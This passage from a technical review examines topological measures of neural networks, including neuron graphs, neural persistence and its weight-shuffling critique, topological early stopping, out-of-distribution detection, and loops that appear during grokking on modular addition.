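In a further experiment, Songdechakraiwut and Wu built a separate graph for each class of images and sorted the resulting 200 graphs per training method into ten clusters. The better topological methods mostly reached purities of about 0.45 to 0.6. The researchers give the chance level as 0.1, but it is higher because each cluster takes the label of its most common class. The score of about 0.2 for the raw correlations is probably closer to chance. On MNIST, Top separated the classes better in dropout networks (0.57) than in unregularized ones (0.47), but on the other two datasets dropout made almost no difference. The correlation pattern depends on the images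 as well as on training, so a comparison of regularizers should use the same mixture of classes for every network.

### Functional persistence and early stopping

In 2024 Ben Zhang and Hongwei Lin followed one network through training instead of comparing finished networks. They called the loops in a neuron graph "functional loops" and proposed measuring a network's complexity by its "functional persistence", a number computed from the graph's topology. They also used this number to decide when to stop training. Ordinary early stopping holds labelled examples out of training for a validation set, whereas a rule based on activations can use the training images themselves.

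Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, track how fast the graph changes instead of how complex it is. After each epoch they compute the correlations over the training set, sort the weights of the edges outside the spanning tree, and measure the distance between this list and the previous epoch's. They ignore an initial period, then stop training when this distance has not fallen by at least ε for a set number of epochs. For convolutional layers, they first reduce each channel's grid of activations to a single number per image, such as its mean or maximum.

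They ran 100 training trials for each comparison and averaged over all settings of the initial period and the waiting time. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they used 10% of the training data. Networks using the graph rule trained on all of that data, while for ordinary early stopping they set aside half or a tenth of it for validation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used the full training set, with a tenth set aside. In the table, negative epochs mean the graph rule stopped training earlier, and positive points mean it led to higher test accuracy. The CIFAR figures come from graphs of the fully connected layers.

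| Dataset | Against validation, half set aside | Against validation, a tenth set aside | Against functional persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −3.0 epochs, +1.57 points | −3.0 epochs, −0.73 points | −9.0 epochs, −1.03 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | −3.3 epochs, +0.70 points | −3.8 epochs, −1.15 points | −17.2 epochs, −1.35 points |
| CIFAR-10 | not tested | −0.4 epochs, +0.95 points | −3.5 epochs, +0.33 points |
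| CIFAR-100 | not tested | −0.3 epochs, +1.18 points | −1.6 epochs, +0.38 points |

On the two smaller datasets, the new rule did better than validation when the validation set took half the data, but worse when it took a tenth. Much of the gain in the first column therefore comes from having twice as many training images. This is a real benefit, but any rule without a validation set would share it, including one that stops after a fixed number of epochs. Functional persistence was more accurate than the new rule on both datasets, but training took longer. With graphs of the convolutional layers, functional persistence was also more accurate on CIFAR-10, by 0.48 points, and on CIFAR-100, by 0.10.

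These experiments barely test early stopping as a regularizer. On MNIST, with a maximum of 50 epochs, a version of the rule based on loop barcodes stopped about 22 epochs later than the validation rule, and its accuracy was 0.40 points higher when a tenth of the data was held out for validation. If longer training had caused serious overfitting, the later stop should have lowered accuracy. A graph that has stopped changing is mainly a sign that the network has stopped learning, which is useful for saving computing time but is little evidence of the size of the generalization gap.

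The choice of ε also matters a great deal. On MNIST with half the data withheld, the rule stopped 3.0 epochs before validation-based stopping at the main setting of 0.01, and 5.2 epochs after it at 0.0001. At 0.1, the rule and a variant based on the bottleneck distance gave identical results on both small datasets, to the last reported decimal. This would be expected if neither distance ever fell by as much as 0.1, because both rules would then stop as soon as the waiting time ran out, regardless of how the graph's topology changed.

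## Measures built from weights, and the test that undid one of them

Some topological measures use a network's weights and ignore its activations. Like a neuron graph, they treat neurons as nodes, but their edges are the network's own connections, so they can be computed without running any images through the network. They matter for the study of activations because the best-known claim that topology reflects regularization is about one of them, neural persistence. In 2023 a second group tested whether neural persistence contains any information beyond the variance of the weights, and found very little. The same test works equally well on activations.

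### From a weight matrix to a score

Bastian Rieck and colleagues defined the score in *Neural Persistence*. They take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest absolute weight in the whole network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. Each weight matrix then becomes a graph in which every neuron of one layer connects to every neuron of the next. As in a neuron graph, the edges enter from strongest to weakest, and each edge of the maximum spanning tree ends a β0 bar, which has length 1 − w for an edge of weight w. One piece never merges with an older one and counts as a bar of length 1. With p = 2, the score of a weight matrix W is

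NP(W) = √( 1 + Σ (1 − w)² )

where the sum runs over the tree's edges. For a matrix that connects n neurons to m neurons, dividing by √(n + m − 1) brings the score into the range from 0 to 1. The score of a network is the average over its weight matrices.

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, use this matrix of scaled weights as an example.

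| | Neuron b₁ | Neuron b₂ | Neuron b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron a₁ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Neuron a₂ | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Neuron a₃ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The edge of weight 1.0 joins a₂ to b₂. The two edges of weight 0.8 join a₁ to b₃ and a₃ to b₂, and the edge of weight 0.7 joins b₁ to a₂. The edge of weight 0.5 between a₁ and b₁ then connects the two remaining pieces. The squared bar lengths are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25, so the score is √1.42, or 1.19. The paper prints 1.29, which does not follow from its formula. Dividing 1.19 by √5 gives 0.53.

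Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so weight decay cannot alter it just by shrinking all the weights by the same factor. The score depends heavily on the largest weight, because all the others are measured against it. If the largest weight in the example doubled and nothing else changed, the other scaled weights would halve and the normalized score would rise from 0.53 to 0.74. A high score therefore means most of the tree's edges are weak compared with the strongest connection in the network.

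### The claim about dropout and batch normalization

To see how regularization affects the score, Rieck and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 650 neurons on MNIST for 40 epochs. They trained 50 without a regularizer, 50 with batch normalization and 50 with 50% dropout, applying each regularizer after the first hidden layer. Batch normalization raised the average score, and dropout raised it further. Test accuracy rose in the same order.

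The neural persistence paper explains the dropout result by comparing dropout to training many overlapping networks at once, which should make each layer more redundant. It also suggests that training methods designed to raise neural persistence might be worth pursuing, but an experiment in its appendix counts against this. Small networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons were initialized with a neural persistence of about 0.90 instead of the usual 0.38. After training on Fashion-MNIST, they reached similar accuracy to networks initialized the usual way. Among the networks that started high and ended between 0.90 and 0.95, validation accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%. A high score therefore doesn't indicate a good network, even if two methods that improve networks also raise it.

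### Stopping without a validation set

The second use of neural persistence was early stopping. As with the rule based on neuron graphs, training runs through a burn-in period and then stops once the score has not risen for a set number of epochs, called the patience. Rieck and colleagues did 100 training runs on Fashion-MNIST and compared this rule with ordinary early stopping at 625 combinations of burn-in and patience. On average, the neural persistence rule stopped 0.53 epochs earlier, and its test accuracy was 0.08 percentage points lower. In many of these combinations, burn-in and patience together exceed the length of training, so neither rule can stop early. These cases contribute differences of zero to the averages, which makes the two rules look more alike than they are.

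In a small convolutional network, a version of the rule adapted to convolutional layers lowered accuracy by up to 4 points and did not raise it at any setting. On CIFAR-10, where the fully connected networks did not train reliably, accuracy rose by almost 10 points at some settings, and training ran up to 15 epochs longer at others.

When most of the training labels were random, ordinary early stopping let training run too long and the network overfitted, while the neural persistence rule stopped training at a stable point. A rule based only on the training loss did about as well as neural persistence in most of these experiments, and usually stopped sooner. It is a serious alternative because, like neural persistence, it needs no validation set, and it requires no extra computation.

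Rieck and colleagues tested one simple weight-based alternative in the original study. When they replaced the score with the norm of all the weights, the stopping rule never ended training. They took this as a sign that neural persistence captures information that would otherwise stay hidden in the weights. But the norm is only one way to summarize the weights, and the variance of the scaled weights behaved very differently.

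### Variance and position

Every neuron's strongest edge belongs to the maximum spanning tree, because that edge is the first to connect the neuron to anything. A tree on n + m neurons has only n + m − 1 edges, so in a large matrix most of them are the strongest edge of some neuron. Neural persistence therefore depends mainly on the largest entry in each row and each column. Girrbach and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the score,

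L = √( Σ_rows (1 − row maximum)² + Σ_columns (1 − column maximum)² )

In 10,000 random matrices with 50 to 500 rows and columns, the normalized score exceeded this bound by only 0.004 on average.

The row and column maxima of a matrix depend on the distribution of its weights and on their positions. The distribution determines how large the biggest of a few hundred randomly chosen weights is likely to be. If the large weights are all in a few rows, the other rows have small maxima and their neurons join the tree late. Rearranging the nine weights of the example shows this effect.

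| | Neuron b₁ | Neuron b₂ | Neuron b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron a₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Neuron a₂ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Neuron a₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The tree now has weights 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, because no connection to a₃ is stronger than 0.1. The normalized score rises from 0.53 to 0.63, although the mean, the variance and every other statistic that ignores the weights' positions are unchanged.

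If neural persistence measures the structure of a trained network, the position of each weight should matter too. Girrbach and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the entries of each trained weight matrix and computing the score again. Their networks had two, three or four weight matrices, hidden layers of 50 to 650 neurons, and ReLU or tanh activation functions. They trained 20 networks per configuration on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten letters and digits.

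In linear classifiers, which have a single weight matrix, shuffling changed the score greatly because the large weights are concentrated on the more informative pixels. The first matrix of the deeper networks also receives pixels, and shuffling changed its score significantly in 60 of 72 configurations. In all the later matrices, shuffling made almost no difference. Most scores changed by less than 0.02, which is about how much they vary between random starts, and none of the 144 tests was significant.

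Those 144 results are slightly weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which assumes that the two sets of values it compares are independent. But a shuffled matrix keeps the variance of its original, so the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and the test is less likely to find a difference. Even without any real effect, 144 independent tests at the 5% level should produce a few false positives, and these produced none. Testing the differences between each network's original and shuffled scores would be more sensitive. The small size of the changes is better evidence that position hardly matters in the later layers than the test results are.

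Shuffling shows that the score of a later layer depends on the distribution of its weights, but it doesn't show which feature of the distribution matters. Girrbach and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line that predicts a network's score from the logarithm of the variance of its scaled weights. They fitted a separate line for each of the 72 combinations of architecture, activation function and dataset, each time using 20 networks trained from different random starts. R² ranged from 0.93 to 0.999, and all but one value exceeded 0.96. Networks with lower variance had higher scores, as in the example with the doubled weight, where the variance falls from 0.124 to 0.085.

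The lines apply only within one architecture. For a fixed distribution of weights, the normalized score falls as the matrix gets larger, even after division by √(n + m − 1). Two networks of different widths can therefore have different scores even if their weights follow the same distribution.

### The regularizers again

Girrbach and colleagues then repeated the comparison of regularizers, with 30 networks per setting. On MNIST they reproduced the original result, in which scores differed between networks trained with dropout, with batch normalization and with neither. The variance of the scaled weights separated the three groups just as well, but in the opposite direction. On Fashion-MNIST, neither measure clearly separated the groups. Girrbach and colleagues believe the original finding is an artifact of MNIST.

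Dropout could raise the score without adding redundancy if it made a few weights larger relative to the rest, which would lower the variance of the scaled weights. However, the shuffling experiment covered only networks trained without dropout or batch normalization, and a regularizer could in principle create structure in the later layers that plain training does not. Shuffling the weights of the regularized MNIST networks would settle the question with very little computation.

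Variance could also replace neural persistence for early stopping. The table compares three rules with ordinary early stopping, with results averaged over burn-in periods of up to 25 epochs and patience of 1 to 10. Deep graph persistence is a modified score, described below. Positive numbers mean training lasted longer or test accuracy was higher than with ordinary early stopping.

| Rule based on | EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
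|---|---|---|---|
| Neural persistence | −0.91 epochs, +0.190 points | +0.68 epochs, +0.032 points | +1.76 epochs, +0.033 points |
| Variance of scaled weights | +1.43 epochs, +0.204 points | +1.99 epochs, +0.050 points | +3.35 epochs, +0.034 points |
| Deep graph persistence | −1.95 epochs, +0.189 points | +0.71 epochs, +0.034 points | −0.49 epochs, +0.027 points |

The three rules gave accuracies within 0.02 points of one another on each dataset. Training lasted one to two epochs longer with the variance rule than with neural persistence.

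Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the original early-stopping results, even after contacting Rieck's group and using its code. They suspect that the networks were trained differently. One possible difference is the learning rate, which is listed as 0.0003 for most networks in the original paper and 0.003 in the later one.

### Using the same logic on activations

Shuffling a weight matrix preserves the mean, the variance and the largest weight exactly, but destroys any pattern in where the weights sit. In a comparison of regularizers, the relevant result is how shuffling changes the difference between the groups' scores. Suppose dropout networks score 0.10 higher than unregularized networks. If the gap is still 0.10 after every network has been shuffled, the preserved properties are enough to produce it. If the gap disappears, it depended on how the weights were arranged.

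A change in the score after scrambling doesn't show that two groups differ in structure. Both could have the same strong structure, which scrambling would remove, while the gap between their scores came entirely from variance. For example, the first layers of Girrbach's networks clearly have structure, but this doesn't show that the structure differs between regularizers.

Activations need a different scramble for each object and each rival explanation.

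| Object | Scramble | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input cloud | Shuffle each column of the activation matrix separately | The mean, variance and distribution of every neuron | All relations between neurons |
| Input cloud | Draw random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance | Position, overall size and effective dimension | Clusters, loops and any other shape beyond a stretched ball |
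| Neuron graph | Reassign the correlations at random to pairs of neurons | The distribution of correlation strengths | Which neurons correlate with which |

The toy layer, whose columns are (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), illustrates the first scramble. If the second column becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), the four images fall on just two points and the loop disappears, though each neuron keeps its mean and variance. But four of the six possible arrangements of the second column give back the four corners of the square, so with only four images, chance usually produces a loop. A researcher therefore has to scramble each network many times and compare its original score with the whole range of scrambled scores.

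The second scramble is stricter because it preserves the differences in size and effective dimension that weight decay or batch normalization could cause. If a gap disappears under this scramble, those differences alone cannot explain it. The third scramble does not enforce the limits that correlations place on one another, so real neuron graphs can have more triangles than scrambled ones for purely mathematical reasons.

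Subtracting each network's average scrambled score from its original score gives the part of the score that the preserved properties cannot explain. The researcher can then compare this remainder between regularizers, using one value per trained network. If nothing remains, a regression like Girrbach's can identify which simple statistic accounts for the score.

### Deep graph persistence

Girrbach and colleagues also tried to repair neural persistence, which in their view has two weaknesses. It follows the variance of the weights, and it averages over layers without accounting for how they connect. To address the variance, their revised measure, deep graph persistence, standardizes each layer by subtracting its mean weight and dividing by the standard deviation. It then takes absolute values and divides them by the largest one in the network, as before.

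To connect the layers, it looks at paths from an input neuron a to an output neuron b. A path is only as strong as its weakest edge, and the method keeps the strength of the best path:

S(a, b) = max over paths from a to b of (the smallest edge weight on the path)

If one path from a to b has weights 0.9 and 0.3 and another has 0.6 and 0.5, their strengths are 0.3 and 0.5, so S(a, b) = 0.5. The values S(a, b) form a single matrix with one row per input and one column per output, and the neural persistence formula turns this matrix into a score. For MNIST the matrix has 784 rows and 10 columns, however many hidden layers the network has.

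The repair removed the dependence on variance. During training, neural persistence and variance moved together in the vast majority of networks, while deep graph persistence showed no consistent relation to variance. But as the table of stopping rules shows, deep graph persistence was no better than neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to judge from the weights alone how well a network generalizes, or even whether training has converged.

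Like the stopping rules based on neuron graphs, all three may work simply because they detect when the network has stopped changing much.

### Activation graphs and unfamiliar images

Gebhart and Schrater built an activation graph for each image to detect adversarial examples. In this graph, if neuron i outputs x_i and connects to neuron j with weight W_ij, the edge between them has weight |W_ij · x_i|.

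In 2021 Théo Lacombe and colleagues used activation graphs for a method they called topological uncertainty. For each layer, the method finds the maximum spanning tree of the activation graph and sorts the tree's edge weights into a list. It then measures the distance between a new image's list and the average list for training images of the class the network predicted. A large distance, averaged over layers, suggests the image is unlike the training data.

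Girrbach and colleagues built a competing method by applying deep graph persistence to activation graphs. They tested how often each method detected that a batch contained corrupted images. One alternative used only the network's output probabilities. Another, MAGDiff, used all the edges in the last layer of the activation graph, without a spanning tree. The table gives detection rates for Gaussian noise in batches of 100 images, averaged over noise levels and the share of images corrupted.

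| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 18.9% | 43.1% | 65.0% |
| MAGDiff | 38.5% | 32.8% | 51.3% |
| Topological uncertainty | 31.3% | 16.1% | 37.2% |
| Deep graph persistence | 50.9% | 40.7% | 79.2% |

Topological uncertainty and deep graph persistence raised false alarms on only about 1% of clean batches. Deep graph persistence detected noise well but was worse than the alternatives at detecting rotated or enlarged images.

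Standardizing each layer, which involves no topology, is enough to produce much of its advantage over topological uncertainty. When Girrbach and colleagues added only this step to topological uncertainty, the detection rate on MNIST rose from 37.2% to 75.1%. Using paths through the network without standardizing gave 67.7%, so either change alone accounts for most of the improvement.

Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the idea to Bayesian networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. For each image, they draw 30 sets of weights, compute the sorted list of tree edges for each draw, and measure how much the lists vary. The average of this variance over layers is the image's predictive topological uncertainty. To decide whether a new collection of images resembles the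 training data, they use a permutation test to compare the distribution of this number in the two collections.

They trained one network each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and tested each network on those three datasets and CIFAR-10. All nine comparisons between different datasets gave p-values below 0.05. (The text describes CIFAR-10 as undetected by the SVHN network, but the results table gives p = 0.026.) Comparing each dataset with itself gave p-values of 0.976, 0.946 and, for Fashion-MNIST, 0.053, which is just above the 0.05 threshold for a false alarm.

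Yeh and Yang did not compare their method with any other detector, and brightness could explain some of its success. Doubling every pixel value doubles the edge weights in the first layer of the activation graph and quadruples their variance. The datasets differ greatly in brightness, since MNIST images are mostly black. In another experiment, Yeh and Yang added a constant to every pixel of Fashion-MNIST, along with random noise, and the test detected the change more often as the constant grew. The mean activation norm, or even the average pixel value, might have detected it too. Neither study of activation graphs compared networks trained with different regularizers.

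### Loops in trained weights

Neural persistence uses only β0, so its spanning tree could miss information carried by loops in the weights. In *Topological Measurement of Deep Neural Networks Using Persistent Homology*, Watanabe and Yamana (2021) looked for such loops. They discard negative weights and divide each positive weight by the sum of all positive weights entering the same neuron. The result, which they call relevance, measures how much one neuron contributes to the next. For neurons in more distant layers, they multiply the relevances along each path and keep the largest product. A path of two steps, each with relevance 0.5, has a product of 0.25. The resulting edges between distant layers make triangles possible, and triangles can fill in loops as the threshold falls.

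They trained networks with 300 and 100 hidden neurons on between one and ten of the MNIST digit classes, keeping ten output neurons throughout. They then stepped through 64 thresholds and counted the loops that disappeared within five steps of appearing.

| Digits in the training data | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of short-lived loops in ten runs | 0 | 96 | 209 | 332 | 131 | 0 | 0 |

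Such loops appeared when some output neurons had no digit to recognize, unless the task was very easy. There were none with five digits and five output neurons, but they appeared again with ten digits and twenty output neurons. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs behaved similarly.

Watanabe and Yamana interpret loops as combinations of neurons acting together. Zhang and colleagues later used this interpretation to explain the extra loops in neuron graphs under batch normalization. A simpler explanation for the total number of loops is the number of weights. On CIFAR-10, wider fully connected layers had about nine times as many loops as narrower ones and, by Watanabe and Yamana's estimate, 8.6 times as many weights. The study did not shuffle the weights or compare regularizers, so it leaves open whether the loops reflect anything beyond network size and the distribution of weights.

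*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) compares loops directly with simpler measurements. Gogulapati treats each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights, and computes the Vietoris–Rips barcode of these points. Gogulapati trained 15 networks on Fashion-MNIST from five random starts. For each start, one network was trained on correct labels, one on labels shuffled once before training, and one on labels reshuffled every epoch. The networks with correct labels reached 89.4% test accuracy. Those with fixed random labels learned 67.9% of their training labels but stayed near 10% test accuracy.

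He scaled every point to length 1, so that only the direction of each neuron's weights mattered, and measured total loop persistence in the third hidden layer. Averaged over training, it was 4.36 with correct labels, 2.74 with fixed random labels and 2.58 with changing ones. Correct labels gave the highest value for all five random starts. But with five pairs, the test he used cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, and correcting for seven comparisons raised the p-value to 0.44, so the study was too small to establish the difference statistically.

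Gogulapati also tried to identify the kind of labels each network was trained on from its first five epochs of training. Topological features gave the correct answer for 60.0% of the networks. Ordinary measurements, such as the loss, the sizes of the weights and gradients, and the distances between the points, gave it for 66.7%, and the two sets combined gave it for 60.0%. The gap is one network out of 15, which is too small to show that the ordinary measurements are better, but adding the topological features to them did not improve the result. Every run used a weight decay of 0.01 and no dropout or batch normalization, so the differences in persistence come from the labels and are not evidence about regularization.

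## Weight decay, learning rate and the loops that appear during training

A network can fit all its training examples, answer new ones at chance level for thousands more steps, and then learn to answer them almost perfectly. This delayed generalization, called grokking, is useful for studying regularization because weight decay keeps acting on the weights during the delay, while training accuracy stays flat. In networks that grok modular arithmetic, a long-lived loop appears in the first layer's activations at about the time the network generalizes. The studies that measured this loop did not vary weight decay while measuring it, so the link to regularization is indirect.

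### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022. They trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on small algorithmic tasks. The most common task is modular addition. Given two integers a and b from 0 to p − 1, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on a fraction of the p² possible pairs.

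Weight decay is central to the usual explanation. Many settings of the weights fit the training pairs, some by storing each answer separately and others by computing the sum with a rule. On this account, storing thousands of answers takes larger weights than computing them, so once the training loss is close to zero, the penalty on the weights favours the rule. The process is slow. With a learning rate of 0.003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.03% per step, so a weight with no other updates would take about 2,300 steps to halve.

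### Numbers on a circle

Addition modulo p can be represented naturally as rotation around a circle. If the number a sits at angle 2πa/p, adding b rotates it by 2πb/p, and adding 1 p times returns it to the start, just as the remainder returns to its starting value. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) looked for this circle in the embedding matrix, which has one row of learned weights for each of the p numbers. The network looks up row a when it receives the number a, so that row is also the first activation a produces. The p rows therefore form a complete input cloud for single numbers, with no sampling. A transformer then adds a vector that depends only on the number's position in the sequence. For any given position, this shifts every point equally, so the distances between points stay the same.

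In the ideal case, the rows for p = 113 are evenly spaced on a unit circle. Neighbouring points are 2 sin(π/113), or 0.056, apart, and at that threshold 113 edges close a loop. The loop disappears near √3, as in the earlier example of a noisy circle, but slightly above it because 113 is not divisible by 3. The most even triangle round the circle has sides spanning 38, 38 and 37 steps, and its longest side is 2 sin(38π/113), or 1.74. The barcode has one β1 bar, of length 1.69.

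Trained networks usually use several circles at once. At frequency k, the number a sits at angle 2πka/p. Because p is prime, any single frequency gives the same set of points in a different order, and so the same barcode. With two frequencies, each number has a position on two circles, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Frequencies 1 and 15 are a convenient example because they arrange the 113 numbers in a square grid on the torus. If both circles have radius 1/√2, every point is still at distance 1 from the centre.

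| Frequencies | β1 bars | Longest bar | Total β1 persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one from 0.056 to 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 1 and 15 | two from 0.41 to 1.27, and 112 from 0.41 to 0.57 | 0.86 | 19.6 |

The two long bars correspond to the two loops around the torus, and the 112 short ones come from the squares of the grid, which fill in as soon as their diagonals are added. Adding a frequency halves the longest bar and makes total persistence almost twelve times as large, although both embeddings represent modular addition perfectly. The extra frequency also increases the distance between the closest pair of numbers from 0.056 to 0.41, which makes them easier to tell apart. With more frequencies, each circle gets smaller and the points spread more thinly over the surface, so the loops become harder to detect.

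### The loop at the transition

Tang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer and a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. They used the primes 113, 149 and 197, trained on 20%, 25% or 30% of the pairs, and ran each setting with five random starts. Training lasted 60,000 steps, with the learning rate and weight decay given above and no dropout.

With p = 197, the transformer fitted its training pairs within a few thousand steps. It generalized after 15,000 to 20,000 steps when trained on 30% of the pairs, and after 35,000 to 45,000 when trained on 20%. The longest β1 bar of the embedding cloud stayed near 0.08 while the transformer was only memorizing. When the transformer generalized, this bar rose sharply to between 0.20 and 0.25, and total β1 persistence rose from about 20 to between 30 and 50. The change was larger in the fully connected network, where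 the longest bar reached 0.29 to 0.35 in the embedding and 0.4 to 0.5 in the third hidden layer.

These numbers are far from those of a single circle. Total persistence rose by 10 or more, while the longest bar grew by less than 0.2, which is under 2% of the rise. The rest must come from many shorter bars, as in the example with two frequencies.

Total persistence is also the less reliable of the two measures. In the third hidden layer of the fully connected network with p = 149, it fell from about 15 to between 8 and 10 while the longest bar grew. In further runs with that architecture, total persistence correlated negatively with test accuracy in every layer (−0.36 to −0.72), while the length of the longest bar correlated positively (0.49 to 0.79).

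Fourier analysis, which splits the embedding matrix into frequencies, gave consistent results. Over training, the matrix's energy moved from a broad spread of frequencies into a few dominant ones. Tang and colleagues also computed accuracy from those frequencies alone and with them removed, and both measures changed along with test accuracy. For this task, Fourier analysis is more specific than a barcode because it identifies which frequencies the network uses, but the researcher has to know in advance that the task is cyclic.

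They also estimated local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the cloud spreads out around a typical point. In the transformer's second layer, it rose to between 20 and 25 during memorization and dropped to about 5 at the transition. Irrelevant variation can hide a loop, so some of the growth in the longest bar may come from an existing circle becoming less noisy.

To test whether the loop depends on generalization, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformer still grokked and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more, the transformer did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the correlation between the longest bar and test accuracy fell from about 0.7–0.8 to 0.08. The longest bar also grew less as more labels were shuffled, which is better evidence because a correlation with test accuracy has to weaken when test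 accuracy barely changes.

On MNIST, which has no cyclic structure, no dominant loop emerged. The longest bar grew slowly, without a jump. Total persistence peaked at 25,000 to 50,000 steps and then declined. A long loop therefore reflects the structure of modular addition and is not a general sign that a network generalizes well.

### Is weight decay responsible?

Tang and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1 in every modular-arithmetic run, so their results cannot show whether stronger decay lengthens the loop or makes it appear earlier. Networks trained on shuffled labels, with the same decay and number of steps but no rule to learn, formed no dominant loop, so weight decay alone is not enough to produce one.

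Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Grokking* that Fourier structure can emerge without weight decay. They trained 48-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, using half of the pairs, with weight decay of 0, 0.1 and 1. They measured structure by the Gini coefficient of the embedding's Fourier spectrum, which is high when a few frequencies hold most of the energy. The coefficient rose sharply at all three settings, and generally reached a higher final level with stronger decay. Randomly rearranging the entries of the trained embedding matrix returned the coefficient to the level of random weights.

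Zhang and colleagues also measured the longest loop in the embedding cloud, which jumped at grokking too. The numbers were in order around the loop, with a correlation near 1 between a number's value and its angle. But they report the effect of weight decay only for the Fourier measure. Weight decay probably strengthens the loop too, since the loop and the Fourier measure reflect the same circles, but the two-frequency example shows that a barcode and a Fourier spectrum need not change together.

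Scale is unlikely to explain the loop, because Tang and colleagues centred and normalized every point cloud before computing its barcode. Weight decay therefore could not have changed the bars merely by shrinking the embedding. They do not specify the normalization, so their bar lengths are hard to compare with those of an ideal circle or those in other studies.

Normalization may also explain a conflicting result. Sun and colleagues followed twelve grokking runs of two-layer transformers on modular addition and multiplication, with p = 97 and p = 113. They used unnormalized activations from 300 test inputs. Total loop persistence fell across the transition in ten runs, by an average of 43.1, and rose by 3.7 and 4.5 in the other two. In the second layer of Tang's transformer, total persistence on normalized test activations rose with test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80. If the activations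 shrank as the networks generalized, raw persistence could fall while normalized persistence rose. This is a guess, because Sun and colleagues did not repeat their measurement with normalized activations.

In the transformer, changes in test accuracy came about 1,000 steps before the matching changes in the barcode. Tang and colleagues saved the network every 500 steps, so the lag is only about two measurements long, but it appeared in all the runs that grokked. In the fully connected network, the two changed at about the same time. The loop did not come first in either network, so it would not give early warning of generalization, and using it to decide when to stop training would have no advantage over using test accuracy.

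Despite the lag, the network may already have had a circle when it generalized. Variation left over from memorization could have hidden the circle from the barcode until, plausibly, weight decay removed that variation. At the settings used here, weight decay would shrink unused parts of the embedding by about a quarter in 1,000 steps. A direct test would be to train several networks until they generalize, then continue training with weight decay on in some and off in others. If the loop grew only in the networks with weight decay, regularization would be removing leftover variation around a structure that the network already used.

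### Learning rate

A large learning rate can also act as a regularizer, since it often leads to simpler models. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) propose a topological reason. They treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. This point cloud consists of weights, but it has consequences for activations.

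Their argument starts from a symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the swap also exchanges the updates that the two neurons receive in training. Let x_i be the position of neuron i and U_i its update before multiplication by the learning rate η. Swapping neurons i and j changes the list of positions by √2·‖x_i − x_j‖ and the list of updates by √2·‖U_i − U_j‖. If K is the fastest rate at which updates can change with position, it follows that

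‖U_i − U_j‖ ≤ K‖x_i − x_j‖

Two nearby neurons thus get nearly the same update, and one training step changes the distance between them by a limited factor:

(1 − ηK)‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ ‖x_i′ − x_j′‖ ≤ (1 + ηK)‖x_i − x_j‖

If η is below 1/K, the left-hand factor is positive and two different neurons can never merge. The step is then a homeomorphism, so it preserves the topology of any shape on which the neurons lie. Above 1/K, neurons can merge but do not have to. The right-hand inequality holds at any learning rate, so identical neurons never separate, and topology can only become coarser. Weight decay on its own multiplies every difference between neurons by 1 − ηλ, which shrinks the cloud without changing its shape.

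For gradient descent, K is the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent tends to raise the sharpness until it reaches about 2/η. At that point ηK is about 2, so a learning rate that started below the threshold ends up above it. Yang and colleagues therefore divide training into a phase that preserves topology and a later phase that simplifies it, and they suggest that the later phase may be related to grokking.

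A test of the theory used MNIST and a network of 1,024 hidden neurons with no weight decay. The neurons started on the surface of a sphere, which has Betti numbers (1, 0, 1). With gradient descent, the Betti numbers stayed the same at a learning rate of 0.02 and changed at 0.5. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, they changed at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.00001, they stayed the same until the sharpness had risen far enough, and then changed.

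The experimental result is consistent with the theory, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A real layer has a finite number of neurons, and in that case the theorem ensures only that different neurons stay different, not that their barcode stays the same. With ηK = 0.1, a hundred steps could bring two neurons almost 38,000 times closer together without merging them. Yang and colleagues counted holes at a threshold of a quarter of the cloud's diameter, and the count at a fixed threshold like this can change at any learning rate.

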